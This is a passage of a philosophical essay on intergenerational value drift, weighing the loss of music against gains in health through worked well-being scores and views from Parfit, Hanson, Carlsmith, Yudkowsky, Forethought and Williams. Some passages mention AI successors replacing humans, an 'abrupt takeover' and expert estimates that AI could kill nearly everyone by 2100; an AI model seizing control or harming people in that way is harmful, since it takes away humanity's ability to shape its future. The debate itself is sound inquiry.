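If ancestors refused to influence their descendants' values, chance, natural selection and other people would still shape them. A child whose parents never mention kindness, for example, still learns about it from other children. Carlsmith doubts that these influences are always better or more legitimate than deliberate choice.

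Ancestors can avoid being the only influence on their descendants. The economist von Weizsäcker (2017) argues in *The Normative Co‐evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* that influences on other people's preferences and values need competition to be legitimate. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly wanted a "fair fight" between attempts to persuade people, and suggested letting each generation revoke earlier generations' decisions as long as it left the next one free to do the same.

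That exception would limit the freedom of people alive now, and Andreas Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that concern for future people's freedom can plausibly justify some such limits. For example, a generation might be free to love its own music and teach it to every child, but not to burn the scores of all other music. Its descendants could then take up the old music again if they came to rate it above 4.

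## How much does a cultural loss weigh against other losses?

Suppose later generations never take up the old music again, but are healthier and safer than anyone alive now. Whether they are better off depends on how much losing that music weighs against the gains in health and safety, and that depends on what makes a life good.

### What makes a life good?

Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever is good for a person in itself. Wealth doesn't qualify, because it is valuable only as a means to other things (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025). Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds, following an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* on which Heathwood has written a commentary. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains much more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if people get what they want. Objective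 list theorists think things like friendship and knowledge are good for people in their own right, not only because people enjoy or want them. Some of these theorists are perfectionists, who think such things are good because they develop what is best in human nature.

In an invented example, a life today scores 80 for health and security and 20 for music. A descendant's life scores 90 for health and security. Instead of music, she has a device that gives her pleasant sensations while she lies still. She gets 20 units of pleasure from it, as much as people now get from music. An objective list theorist rates it at 5, because using the device takes no skill, expresses nothing, and gives her nothing to share with anyone.

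pleasure: (90 + 20) − (80 + 20) = +10

objective list: (90 + 5) − (80 + 20) = −5

The hedonist and the list theorist agree about everything that happens to her, but the hedonist counts it as a gain of 10 and the list theorist as a loss of 5. If the list theorist rated the device at 10 or more, both would agree that she was no worse off.

For a desire theorist, the result depends on what the descendant wants. If she wants the device as much as people now want music, she gains 10. If she longs for music and the device only distracts her, she may score nothing for it and lose 10. The case is harder if she has never heard music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what either life is like, so he stays. Many desire theorists therefore look at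 what people would want if they knew all the facts. Even then, on the encyclopedia's account, satisfying a desire benefits only someone who actually has it. A concert would not benefit the descendant until she wanted one.

A perfectionist would ask how much skill and effort people need to use the device. If producing good sensations with it took ten years of practice, it might deserve 20 points, and the descendant would gain 10. But human nature might change over ten thousand years. If music develops our nature and not hers, a perfectionist has to decide whose nature matters. Most philosophers assume that one account of well-being fits everybody, though some would use different accounts for humans and other beings.

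### Doubts about pleasure and lists

For a strict hedonist, a cultural loss matters only if it reduces pleasure, a view that is hard to accept in extreme cases. The encyclopedia describes a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years as a human being and life as an oyster, which feels only very faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life must be better. *Philosophy through Science Fiction Stories* goes further and describes turning the whole solar system into "hedonium", whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. This material might have no experience of art, literature or music. A strict hedonist should welcome the change, even though the cultural loss would be close to total.

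Some hedonists accept these conclusions. Others point out that people get more pleasure from reading or playing games when they care about these activities for their own sake. Our belief that music matters apart from pleasure might then be useful without being true. This is a serious reply, but it can explain away almost any belief about what is good, including the belief that pleasure is good.

John Stuart Mill tried to remain a hedonist while ranking Shakespeare above animal pleasures. He thought some pleasures were better in kind, and that people who had experienced both kinds could tell which were better. If he was right, 20 units of pleasure from music might be worth more than 20 from the device. Critics have long answered that anyone who ranks pleasures by something other than how pleasant they are is no longer a hedonist.

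Objective lists have the opposite problem. Suppose the descendant's government bans the device and makes her attend concerts of the old music, which bore her. A list theorist might think the concerts are good for her even though she neither wants nor enjoys them. A hybrid theory avoids this problem by counting the goods on the list as benefits only for people who enjoy or want them. These are the scores for her whole life, compared with 100 for a life today.

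| | Device she enjoys | Old music that bores her |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 110 | 90 |
| Objective list | 95 | 110 |
| Hybrid | 95 | 90 |

On a pure list theory, the compulsory concerts are the best outcome. On the hybrid theory, she is worse off than people today with or without the concerts, but the concerts make her even worse off. The hybrid seems the most plausible of the three because it explains how someone can regret a cultural loss and still not want to force the old culture on people who no longer care for it. A pure list theorist doesn't have to support compulsion either, since someone can think that music is good for everyone and that governments should leave people alone.

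These comparisons with a life today can understate the loss. If medicine would have improved anyway, the descendant could have had both her better health and music she loved, for a total of 110. Compared with that, the device leaves her 15 points worse off on the list theory and no worse off on the pleasure theory. Anyone deciding whether to prevent a cultural loss should use this comparison, unless the changes that ended the music also produced the better health.

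### The frustrated wishes of the dead

The people who wanted music to last may have lost something too. Hedonists would say that they have not, because the dead feel nothing. Desire theorists can't dismiss the loss so easily, because they think what matters is whether a person's wishes come true, not how the person feels. Their view can explain why many people would refuse to use a machine Robert Nozick imagined, which could give them any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that it wasn't real. They want to write the novel, not just to feel as if they had. But on this view, a person's wish could also fail after they die.

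Parfit thought that some limit was necessary. If the stranger he met on the train succeeds years later, it is hard to believe that her success makes his life better. He therefore considered a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life, such as a man's desire to be a good parent. Parfit thought this desire could fail after the man's death, if the way he raised his children turned out to have ruined their lives. By the same reasoning, a woman who spent forty years building a choir school may have had a less successful life if it closes soon after her funeral, while someone who only hoped that people would go on singing would lose nothing if they stopped.

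The loss to the dead when their culture disappears is probably small compared with the effects on the living. Suppose a million people built a musical tradition, and each of their lives is worse by one point because it died out. The total loss is a million points, and it occurs only once. If each later generation also has a million people, and each of them gains 10 points from the change, the gain is ten million points in every generation. The wishes of the dead could determine whether the change was a loss overall only if it made very little difference to the living.

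Counting these wishes also means counting less attractive ones. According to Hanson, many ancients would have wanted their descendants to honour their gods and family lines. A desire theorist could set aside the wishes about gods if they depended on false beliefs, but a person can want their family line to continue without holding any false belief. If the end of music would wrong the dead, then modern life probably already wrongs many of them.

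### From worse songs to extinction

Descendants could lose far more than music. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander lists what he would want to know about artificial successors before accepting them in place of humans. Much of his list would apply equally to biological descendants.

Alexander puts consciousness first, and thinks that erasing it from the universe forever would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". He would also more readily accept successors who were clearly separate individuals than a single hive mind. He puts art, science, philosophy and curiosity next. Some science would survive in almost any successor, because even a machine that cared only about making paperclips would study physics to make more of them. Art is less certain to survive. Alexander suspects that it may come mostly from people's drive to show off to one another,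 and that music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

He also considers whether humans and AIs will merge, which he doubts, since people have never merged with their swords or laptops. His last concern is that humans might be replaced by force. If aliens were coming to kill everyone on Earth, he would want humanity to fight them off, even if they were conscious and had hopes and dreams like ours. People have rights to life, liberty and property, so replacing them violently could be wrong no matter how good the replacements' music was.

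Strangeness alone doesn't bother him. In his optimistic story, the successors' art might mean no more to us than James Joyce's *Ulysses* would to a caveman, but it would still be art. By that standard, simpler songs are a small loss, and the end of music is a larger one, though other arts might partly make up for it. The end of all art would be worse still, but people could still love one another and make discoveries.

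How bad the end of consciousness would be depends on which theory of well-being is correct. A hedonist would consider it as bad as extinction, even if unconscious machines went on composing symphonies. A desire theorist might think that machines could have desires without feeling anything, and that satisfying those desires would have some value. Some people think that a world containing only a Vermeer painting would be better than an empty one. They could find some value in a universe of unheard symphonies, though surely not much.

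Hanson thinks the worst of these losses are unlikely. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that people are giving AIs tendencies to value laughter, love, friendship, art and music because they want AIs to share their world. In Lantz's retelling, Hanson also tells Aaronson that laughter, love and law exist for functional reasons, so some version of them should last. This argument is less reassuring for music, which may have no function to keep it going if Alexander is right that it is a by-product.

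Extinction is the extreme case. Rendall reports that the legal scholar Richard Posner put its cost at $600 trillion in 2004 and called the figure very conservative. Parfit argued that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Rendall cites one estimate that it would be roughly a million times worse.

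The numbers from the earlier case give a rough way to compare musical decline with extinction. On the list theory, the descendant's life is worth 95 when it could have been worth 110, a loss of about 14 per cent. If everyone who ever lives will suffer the same loss, it is as bad as a 14 per cent chance of immediate extinction. That seems surprisingly bad for a change in musical taste, but it follows from assuming that the loss is permanent and universal, and that no later generation invents anything as good as music. Under the same assumptions, a loss of one point per life would be as bad as a just under 1 per cent chance of extinction.

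### Can enough people make up for Mozart?

If we add up lives in this way, a population 16 per cent larger with the device would have a slightly higher total than the original population with music, since 95 × 1.16 is just over 110. Many people would deny that more listeners to something worse can make up for losing something excellent.

Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, tried to defend that denial. He imagined a series of changes, each of which takes a little from the best-off people and gives much more to others who are worse off. The world also loses Mozart's music in the first change, Haydn's in the next, then Venice, and then Verona. The series ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, with nothing good in them but "muzak and potatoes". Parfit suggested that people should refuse the first change, because losing one of the best things in life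 makes the world worse even if the change greatly benefits people overall. He called this view perfectionism too, though it concerns what makes a world good rather than what is good for each person in it.

On this view, it matters much more whether great music disappears than how often people hear it. Parfit would have minded the crowded world less if everyone in it had one of the best experiences once in their lives. The view also applies only to the best things. Nobody should deny the poor great benefits to save a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*.

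Parfit saw serious problems with this view. The quality of music declines fairly smoothly from Mozart through Haydn and others down to muzak, so it is hard to explain why the best should outweigh any amount of the nearly best. He also thought that preventing great suffering should not always come second to preserving great art. He admitted that the view sometimes seemed to him "crazy", but he saw no other way to avoid preferring the world of muzak and potatoes. The view is most persuasive as a reason to give extra weight to the complete loss of something excellent, and it is much harder to defend giving that loss unlimited weight.

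### When would it be better if the heirs had never existed?

In Lantz's version of their talk, Mowshowitz asked Hanson to imagine a grandchild who squanders the fortune Hanson left them. Hanson might merely be sad, or he might wish the grandchild had never been born and want to burn his legacy. Mowshowitz asked how bad things would have to get before Hanson wished people had never built AI. Hanson answered that they would have to be so bad that he would rather humanity had lived another X years and then gone extinct.

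He did not say what X was, but for someone who adds up value over time, almost any future would pass this test. Suppose that without AI humanity would last another 10,000 years, each worth 100 points, for a total of a million points. A billion-year future would match that total if it averaged a thousandth of a point per year.

Parfit's paper gives a reason not to add up value like this. He compared living another hundred years, all of extremely high quality (the Century of Ecstasy), with living forever on muzak and potatoes (the Drab Eternity). He preferred the century, and thought no number of drab days could be as good for him. Someone who thinks the same about civilisations could prefer 10,000 splendid years to a billion drab ones. For that person, Hanson's test is much harder to pass.

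Musical decline alone would still belong at the sad end of Mowshowitz's range. Even on the least favorable theory, the descendant with the device has a life worth 95, and hardly anyone would wish she had never existed.

### The price of preventing change

A loss of 15 points per life may be well worth preventing if prevention requires little sacrifice. Hanson thinks that reliably preventing drift would require enormous sacrifices. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he predicts that a strong world government could exist within a few centuries, managing economic competition, population and value drift. Colonies around other stars would threaten this control because they would be too far away to supervise. If even one broke free and kept expanding, its descendants could undo everything the government had achieved, so the government would be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable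 distance. A commenter on the post notes that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and asks what sort of tyranny could prevent every escape forever.

The same thing could happen without a tyrant. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson worries that voters who can clearly see one big change coming will stop it, then stop the next one, until progress ends.

Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, each able to support about ten billion people. If all those lives matter equally, a civilisation that kept its music but never left the Sun would have given up almost everything to avoid losing 14 per cent. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but only for people who think that creating more good lives makes the world better. Someone who cares mainly about those who will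 exist anyway would see much less reason to settle other stars.

A delay would cause a far smaller loss than a permanent ban. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from extinction and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson collects suggested lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years, though *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes him as suggesting tens of thousands. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up 0.001 per cent of that time.

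Bostrom made a similar calculation about existential risk, the danger that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. For a utilitarian, he concluded, reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But *The standard case for delaying AI* objects that this reasoning doesn't carry over to cases in which civilisation survives under AI control, because its future may still have a great deal of value. The same is true of cultural loss. Reflection could save only the difference between a future with music and one without it. It is worth the delay if:

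chance of saving the music × share of value saved > length of delay ÷ length of future

With 14 per cent of the value at stake, a delay of 10,000 years would be worthwhile if its chance of saving the music were more than about 1 in 14,000. A million-year delay would need a chance of more than about 1 in 140.

Hanson's main objection is that the reflection might never end. Small choices by many people add up to changes that nobody can reverse, so preventing all such changes would take a far more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war would. After centuries without such changes, people would be used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. The reflection would then itself have caused a large and permanent change in values.

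This objection greatly changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the reflection becomes permanent, and that this would destroy nearly all the value of the future. A 10,000-year reflection would then need about a 7 per cent chance of saving the music, roughly a thousand times the earlier figure. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Hanson quotes, thinks the world could become safe with a bare minimum of binding international rules. That might prevent extinction, but it is hard to see how it could stop gradual cultural change.

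The people who live during a delay also matter. Bostrom notes that faster technological progress might let some people already alive live much longer, so anyone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance safety against the risk that those people will die of old age before the technology arrives. A delay of 10,000 years is very long for them, whatever fraction of the future it takes up.

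Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Protecting one tradition could require even less sacrifice, because a society can pay for teachers, instruments and recordings while everything else changes. If protecting the tradition made each person's life worse by a hundredth of a point, it would be worth doing if it had more than a 1 in 1,500 chance of saving the 15 points.

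## Why do people judge the stakes so differently?

The 15 points came from one invented rating of one future. Other careful people would say that the same future loses nothing, or almost everything. To compare these views, suppose that in ten thousand years our descendants are healthy, free and fond of one another. They study the stars and raise their children with care. None of them makes music or wants to, and they spend their evenings on a pastime that nobody alive today could understand.

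### How narrow is the target?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that unless the future inherits human values reliably and in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. He thinks human values have several dimensions, and that losing a single one can make the rest worthless. He would still welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share.

Besides a mind without boredom, Yudkowsky imagines one that lives in something like Nozick's experience machine, forever feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He thinks such values would not come back once lost, because nobody would be left who wanted them.

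Yudkowsky adds that only some losses are like this, and music doesn't look like one of them. Our descendants are conscious, have real friends, and keep learning new things, so he might well count their world as a success.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think a future could fall short in many more ways. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. On easygoing views, a wide range of futures comes close to the best, while on fussy views only a narrow range does. The summary in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives one example of a fussy view, which treats the value of a future as the product of many factors, so that doing badly on one ruins the total.

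Suppose there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and music is one of them.

| Future | Average of the scores | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| All ten factors at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1, music at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

If the new pastime gives our descendants a tenth of what music gives people now, the second row describes their situation. Two people who agree about everything that happens can still disagree about how much is lost. Someone who averages thinks our descendants have lost 9 per cent of what was possible, while someone who multiplies thinks they have lost 90 per cent.

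Forethought defines amounts of value by gambles, so we can test these numbers by asking which gambles people would take. If a future is worth 0.10, then an 11 per cent chance of the best future, with an 89 per cent chance of extinction, is better than getting that future for certain. Hardly anyone would take that gamble to get music back, but many more people would take it to avoid a future in which nobody was conscious. So multiplying seems right for a few factors, such as consciousness, and wrong for music.

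MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do almost anything they want, and have restored the natural world. Even this society could go badly wrong by some moral standards if, for example, its people owned conscious digital beings or banned some of the best experiences as unnatural.

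For people who judge the future by adding up the good lives in it, as in the earlier argument for settling other stars, descendants who never left the solar system would have lost nearly everything, and giving up music would hardly matter.

A future can achieve a tiny fraction of what was possible and still be wonderful for everyone in it. Some people judge the stakes by how good life will be, and others by how much better it could have been, so they can give very different answers even when they agree about whether anyone in that future is badly off.

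### Are other people's values dangerous too?

Yudkowsky was mainly worried about machines. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's argument should apply only to them. Carlsmith's version uses "extremal Goodhart", named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The idea is that two standards can agree about ordinary cases but disagree when someone searches a huge range of possibilities for whatever scores highest on one of them.

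Scott Alexander likens moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if each group remade the universe to fit its principles, the utilitarians might fill it with drugged, blissful rats and the believers with endless hymns.

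Humans also differ from one another in what they value. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine, but Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians might split into factions over which pleasure is best. A person's own values could change after a documentary or a love affair. If differences like these were enough to ruin the future, each person could trust only their present self with it.

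Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people would make a future far better than one full of paperclips. But anyone who fears machines because their values would differ slightly from ours needs to explain why the same fear doesn't apply to our grandchildren.

Part of the explanation may be that small differences in values usually do little harm. Suppose a woman and a man each rate a million possible futures, both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.9. Her favourite will be about 4.9 standard deviations above her average. On average it will be about 4.4 above his, so he loses only a tenth of what his own favourite would have given him. Disaster requires the correlation to collapse among the extreme futures, and Carlsmith notes that people who argue that small differences lead to disaster need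 to say much more about when and why it would.

Somebody also has to be searching that hard, and descendants who quarrel, compromise and muddle along, as people always have, aren't choosing the best of a million futures by anyone's standard. Their values may still drift a long way, as in the random-walk model. According to Lantz, Hanson says many people he talks to expect values that drift for long enough to become ones they would find worthless, because they value only a small part of the space of possible values. Aaronson objects that nobody has said how likely descendants are to end up in each part of that space. If they are very unlikely to acquire horrible values, it doesn't matter whether nearly all conceivable values are horrible.

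### Would people's values converge?

A narrow target is less worrying if our descendants will aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives several reasons to doubt that they will.

People today widely agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate goals can agree on them. A hedonist and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both build hospitals. Once everybody is healthy and rich, the hedonist may want to turn life into undifferentiated bliss, and the other will object. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who are close together after ten metres could be far apart after a hundred miles.

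Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after an intense campaign by the US government, when its president said he had received a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, which shows that people can sincerely come to agree without being persuaded by an argument. Trade, conquest and the wish to fit in may keep our descendants alike. People who fear endless divergence would find some comfort in that, but people who want our descendants to converge on the truth would not.

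Greater wealth might make people more generous, since they can spend only so much on themselves. Forethought finds little sign of this among billionaires. It estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn. Future people might also want new things for themselves, such as a galaxy for its own sake.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is a more promising route to a mostly great future than general agreement. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, the minority could take every other reachable galaxy, and each would get almost everything it wanted. Music lovers could make a similar bargain to keep some places where people still sing. That bargain would satisfy Ruth if she wants music to exist somewhere, but not if she wants everyone to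 have it.

Arguments like these can change an estimate substantially. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. He now says 5 to 10 per cent. His estimate changed this much in a few years even though he has thought about the question a great deal, which is a reason not to rely heavily on anyone's number.

### Realists and anti-realists

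Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny it. Which view someone holds doesn't settle how much they worry about drift. Realists are not necessarily calmer about it, even though they can believe their descendants might be discovering moral truths. Anti-realists don't have to define every departure from present values as a loss.

If realism is true, a change in values can be a discovery or a mistake, but we need more than realism to know which. If music is good whatever anyone thinks of it, our descendants are missing something, but if their pastime is better, we are the ones missing out. Lantz suggests that moral improvement may be something like a law of nature, because he thinks most people offered a random year in history or the year a century later would pick the later one. But they might pick it for its better dentistry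 rather than its morals. And, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, people now were brought up on modern values, so naturally history seems to them to have moved in the right direction.

They also think that if there is a correct moral view, it would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. People might learn it and not act on it, or avoid learning it, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. So a moral realist's descendants may miss the truth, or they may find it and live in a way that horrifies him, even though he would have to admit that they were right.

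For the simplest kind of anti-realist, one future is better than another if she prefers it. She judges a future worse when it has less of what she now wants, but its people can want different things without making it worse. Suppose Ruth holds this view and wants her descendants to live by values they chose for themselves. She can then prefer a world where people freely gave up music to one where they keep singing out of duty. A departure from her values is by definition a loss only if she wants later people to share them.

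Many anti-realists judge change by what they would want after careful reflection, not by what they want today. They can also call a change a discovery or an error, depending on whether it brings descendants closer to the values they would reach on reflection or takes them further away. But reflection may lead different people to different values. Yudkowsky, quoted by Carlsmith, points out that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, whereas nothing comparable corrects a person who wants the wrong things. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people would have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their own preferences and how far they are willing to let reflection change their values. They see no reason for everyone to make the same choices.

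This is a strong argument against exact agreement, but only a fussy view needs it. Rough agreement is enough for an easygoing anti-realist who would be content with conscious beings leading varied lives among real friends. She can worry much less about the next ten thousand years than a fussy realist who thinks there is one right answer and that people will probably miss it.

### Lineage or likeness

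How we judge the descendants without music also depends on what we think connects us to them. Hanson raised this in a May 2023 post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, called *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* Genes, culture and accident all shape a person, and he asks which of these influences she now embraces and which she would discard as random error. At one extreme, she endorses every accident that shaped her choices. At the other, she sees herself as a product of genetic and cultural selection whose core value is to keep winning, and she counts anything in her that won't help her descendants spread as an error.

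Someone at the first extreme would mourn the loss of music, along with almost every other change, while someone at the second would welcome the loss if people without music had more children.

Hanson leans towards the second. He accepts that evolution made people partial to their own side. In Lantz's version, he calls a side "fertile" if favouring it spreads one's genes or culture, as favouring one's family does. Favouring one's own generation over later ones doesn't do this, and neither does favouring people on Earth over people in space while everyone's genes are still on Earth. In Quillette he calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight one's descendants for being strange. He also expects creatures loyal to their lineage to win out over those loyal to their present form, because they are more willing to adapt.

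That forecast may well be right, but it doesn't settle what anyone should care about. As Aaronson told Hanson, only moral reasoning, not evolution, can settle which partialities to have. Hanson answered that evolution might supply a moral reason, but it is hard to see how. If Ruth learns that lineages without music will outcompete the others, she has a reason to expect music to disappear, but not to be glad about it. And if the fear of strangers is suspect because it evolved, the habit of indulging one's descendants is suspect for the same reason.

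In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defines a thing's descendants very broadly, as any similar things it causes that tend to cause more of the same. Technically this covers the pebbles that a kicked pebble knocks forward and the novels that another novel inspires. One reader replied that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way. Another said that people care about particular human beings and about traits that humans share, and seldom about descendants as such. Hanson partly accepts this second point in his list of which descendants most deserve indulgence, which includes those that inherit more of one's features.

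McCluskey treats descendants' likeness to us as a matter of degree. He complains that Hanson and his opponents both talk as if AIs would be either entirely our descendants or not at all. He cares how much of his genes and culture they carry. He notes that mothers are choosy about who fathers their children, and that fathers often want to know whether the children they support are theirs. He also notes that Hanson sounds more worried about alien values when the heirs are Amish than when they are AIs. By McCluskey's standard, descendants who lost music but kept nearly everything else would still be mostly ours.

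Mowshowitz defends partiality more openly. In Lantz's account, he thinks it would be worse to have no preference about how the universe turns out. He likes the idea of people in space, but thinks it makes some sense to worry that they might return stronger than us, having given up music and art. He agrees with Hanson that the line between humans and AIs is a stand-in for other things he cares about. Drift makes this stand-in less reliable, because descendants who had given up music would still count as human.

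In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), published a year before Hanson's conversations, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that being human has moral value of its own, above happiness. His "Shakespeare Test" asks whether a future civilisation still has something of Shakespeare's world in it and can appreciate his plays. Our descendants would probably pass. The first line of *Twelfth Night*, which calls music the food of love, would puzzle them, but they would understand jealousy and ambition. Hoel is therefore strict about what kind of minds the future contains but tolerant of changes in their culture. He accepts that a future that passes his test may also have racism and religious wars. One reader replied that humanness drives people to wipe out other species and is the first thing they should get rid of.

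A more serious problem with Hoel's argument is that he calls inhuman societies horrors while saying that present ethics can't be applied to them. To a planet-wide mind, he says, the murder of one individual might matter less than a sneeze. If we can't judge such societies, we can't condemn them either. He could reply that the horror is in the break with us, and he does compare it to finding a baby turned overnight into an unrecognisable creature. But then he is objecting to how the future departs from us, not to what life in it is like.

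In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson argues that partiality drives much of the disagreement. He reports that people who feel more partial to humans over AIs tend to expect slower changes in human values and a lasting human core. They also tend to attribute past changes in values to reason, and to think that goodwill does more than law to keep the peace. Hanson finds it hard to explain why these beliefs go together unless partiality is behind them, though he allows that the beliefs can also influence partiality.

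Some of the pattern has a simpler explanation. People who believe that human values have a lasting core, and that machines may lack it, have a good reason to trust human descendants more. Even people who started without any bias could come to favor human descendants by reasoning this way.

### Speed and distance

Aaronson tolerates gradual change partly because of continuity. In Lantz's version, he says he has little in common with himself at two but still identifies with that child, because he identifies with himself at thirty, who could identify with himself at twenty, and so on back. He also worries that an abrupt takeover would leave people much less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

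The second reason is the better one. If music faded over five hundred generations, people in any of them could notice and revive it. If it vanished in ten years, musicians would lose their work and nobody would have time to find out what else was being lost. Slow change therefore does less harm to people alive at the time and is easier to correct. Someone who cares only about the end result will still judge the two cases alike. The comparison with a child is also weaker than it looks, because most two-year-olds don't have projects that they abandon as adults.

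The philosopher Bernard Williams thought a society could be so distant from ours that we could not judge it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he distinguished real confrontations between ways of life from notional ones. A confrontation is real if people could actually adopt the other way of life, in their own circumstances, without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality. Our confrontation with the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai is only notional, because the societies that gave those lives their point no longer exist.

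Williams thought there is little point in calling a way of life distant from our own right or wrong, a view he called the relativism of distance. He didn't extend it to foreign societies of the present, since today's societies all have to deal with one another, and he thought justice might be an exception even for the past.

Our descendants' evenings seem to fit Williams's account, because nobody alive can take up their pastime. He would say that we are in no position to call their way of life better or worse than ours, which is different from saying that they have lost nothing. Hoel also thinks that remote societies escape our ethics, but he concludes that we should prevent them. Williams instead saw reason not to fix particular values in future societies, unless people were convinced that their values were objective, a conviction he considered misguided. He still favoured handing on free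 inquiry and reflection, though he acknowledged that even this suits some ways of life better than others.

We can't affect the samurai, but we can affect future generations, and someone deciding whether to endow a music school has to form some view of what it will be worth. Williams could answer that the school's first pupils are close enough for us to judge, that their grandchildren can judge the next few generations, and so on. But then nobody is ever in a position to object to the whole change from music to no music.

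It seems acceptable to treat our distant descendants' pastimes as beyond our criticism, but much less acceptable to treat their cruelty that way. If they tortured animals for fun, few people would agree that a gap of ten thousand years excused them. Even if we made an exception for matters of justice, it isn't clear that it would cover the animals.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

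Evidence could, in principle, settle some of these disputes. Surveys could show whether values are changing faster, if researchers keep them going for long enough. Researchers could look for a human core by comparing the values of societies with very different histories and technologies. To test whether reflection leads people to agree, they could recruit people from many cultures, give them months to think and argue, and see whether their judgements converge. Lasting disagreement would probably be more informative than agreement, which might come from a wish to get along. Researchers could also test Hanson's theory of partiality by following people over time to see whether they become partial to humans before or after they come to believe in a human core.

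Even factual disputes can be hard to resolve. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* quotes a press report on the Karger and Tetlock study that prompted Hanson's conversations. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill nearly everyone by 2100 at 3.9 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. These estimates differ tenfold even though they cover less than a century. Most of the evidence about the next ten thousand years will arrive too late to help anyone now alive.

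McCluskey guesses that differences in values explain only about 10 per cent of the disagreement over AI safety. The share must be larger for drift in tastes and culture, because people still disagree about how much the descendants without music have lost, even though the example stipulates the main facts about them.

No survey or experiment can show whether to average the factors or multiply them, whether to be loyal to a lineage or to its present form, or whether distance puts a society beyond judgement. The dispute about realism would also be hard to settle this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that readers who find realism confusing could ask instead whether humans, aliens and AIs would all reach the same moral views from their different starting points. Such agreement would be striking, but competition might have produced it by shaping them all in the same way.

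People can still find out what their own views commit them to. If someone multiplies the factors and then refuses to risk extinction for an 11 per cent chance of the best future, she has learned that she doesn't weigh music as heavily as she thought. If she would take the gamble, her view is consistent, and no further fact about our descendants would prove her wrong.
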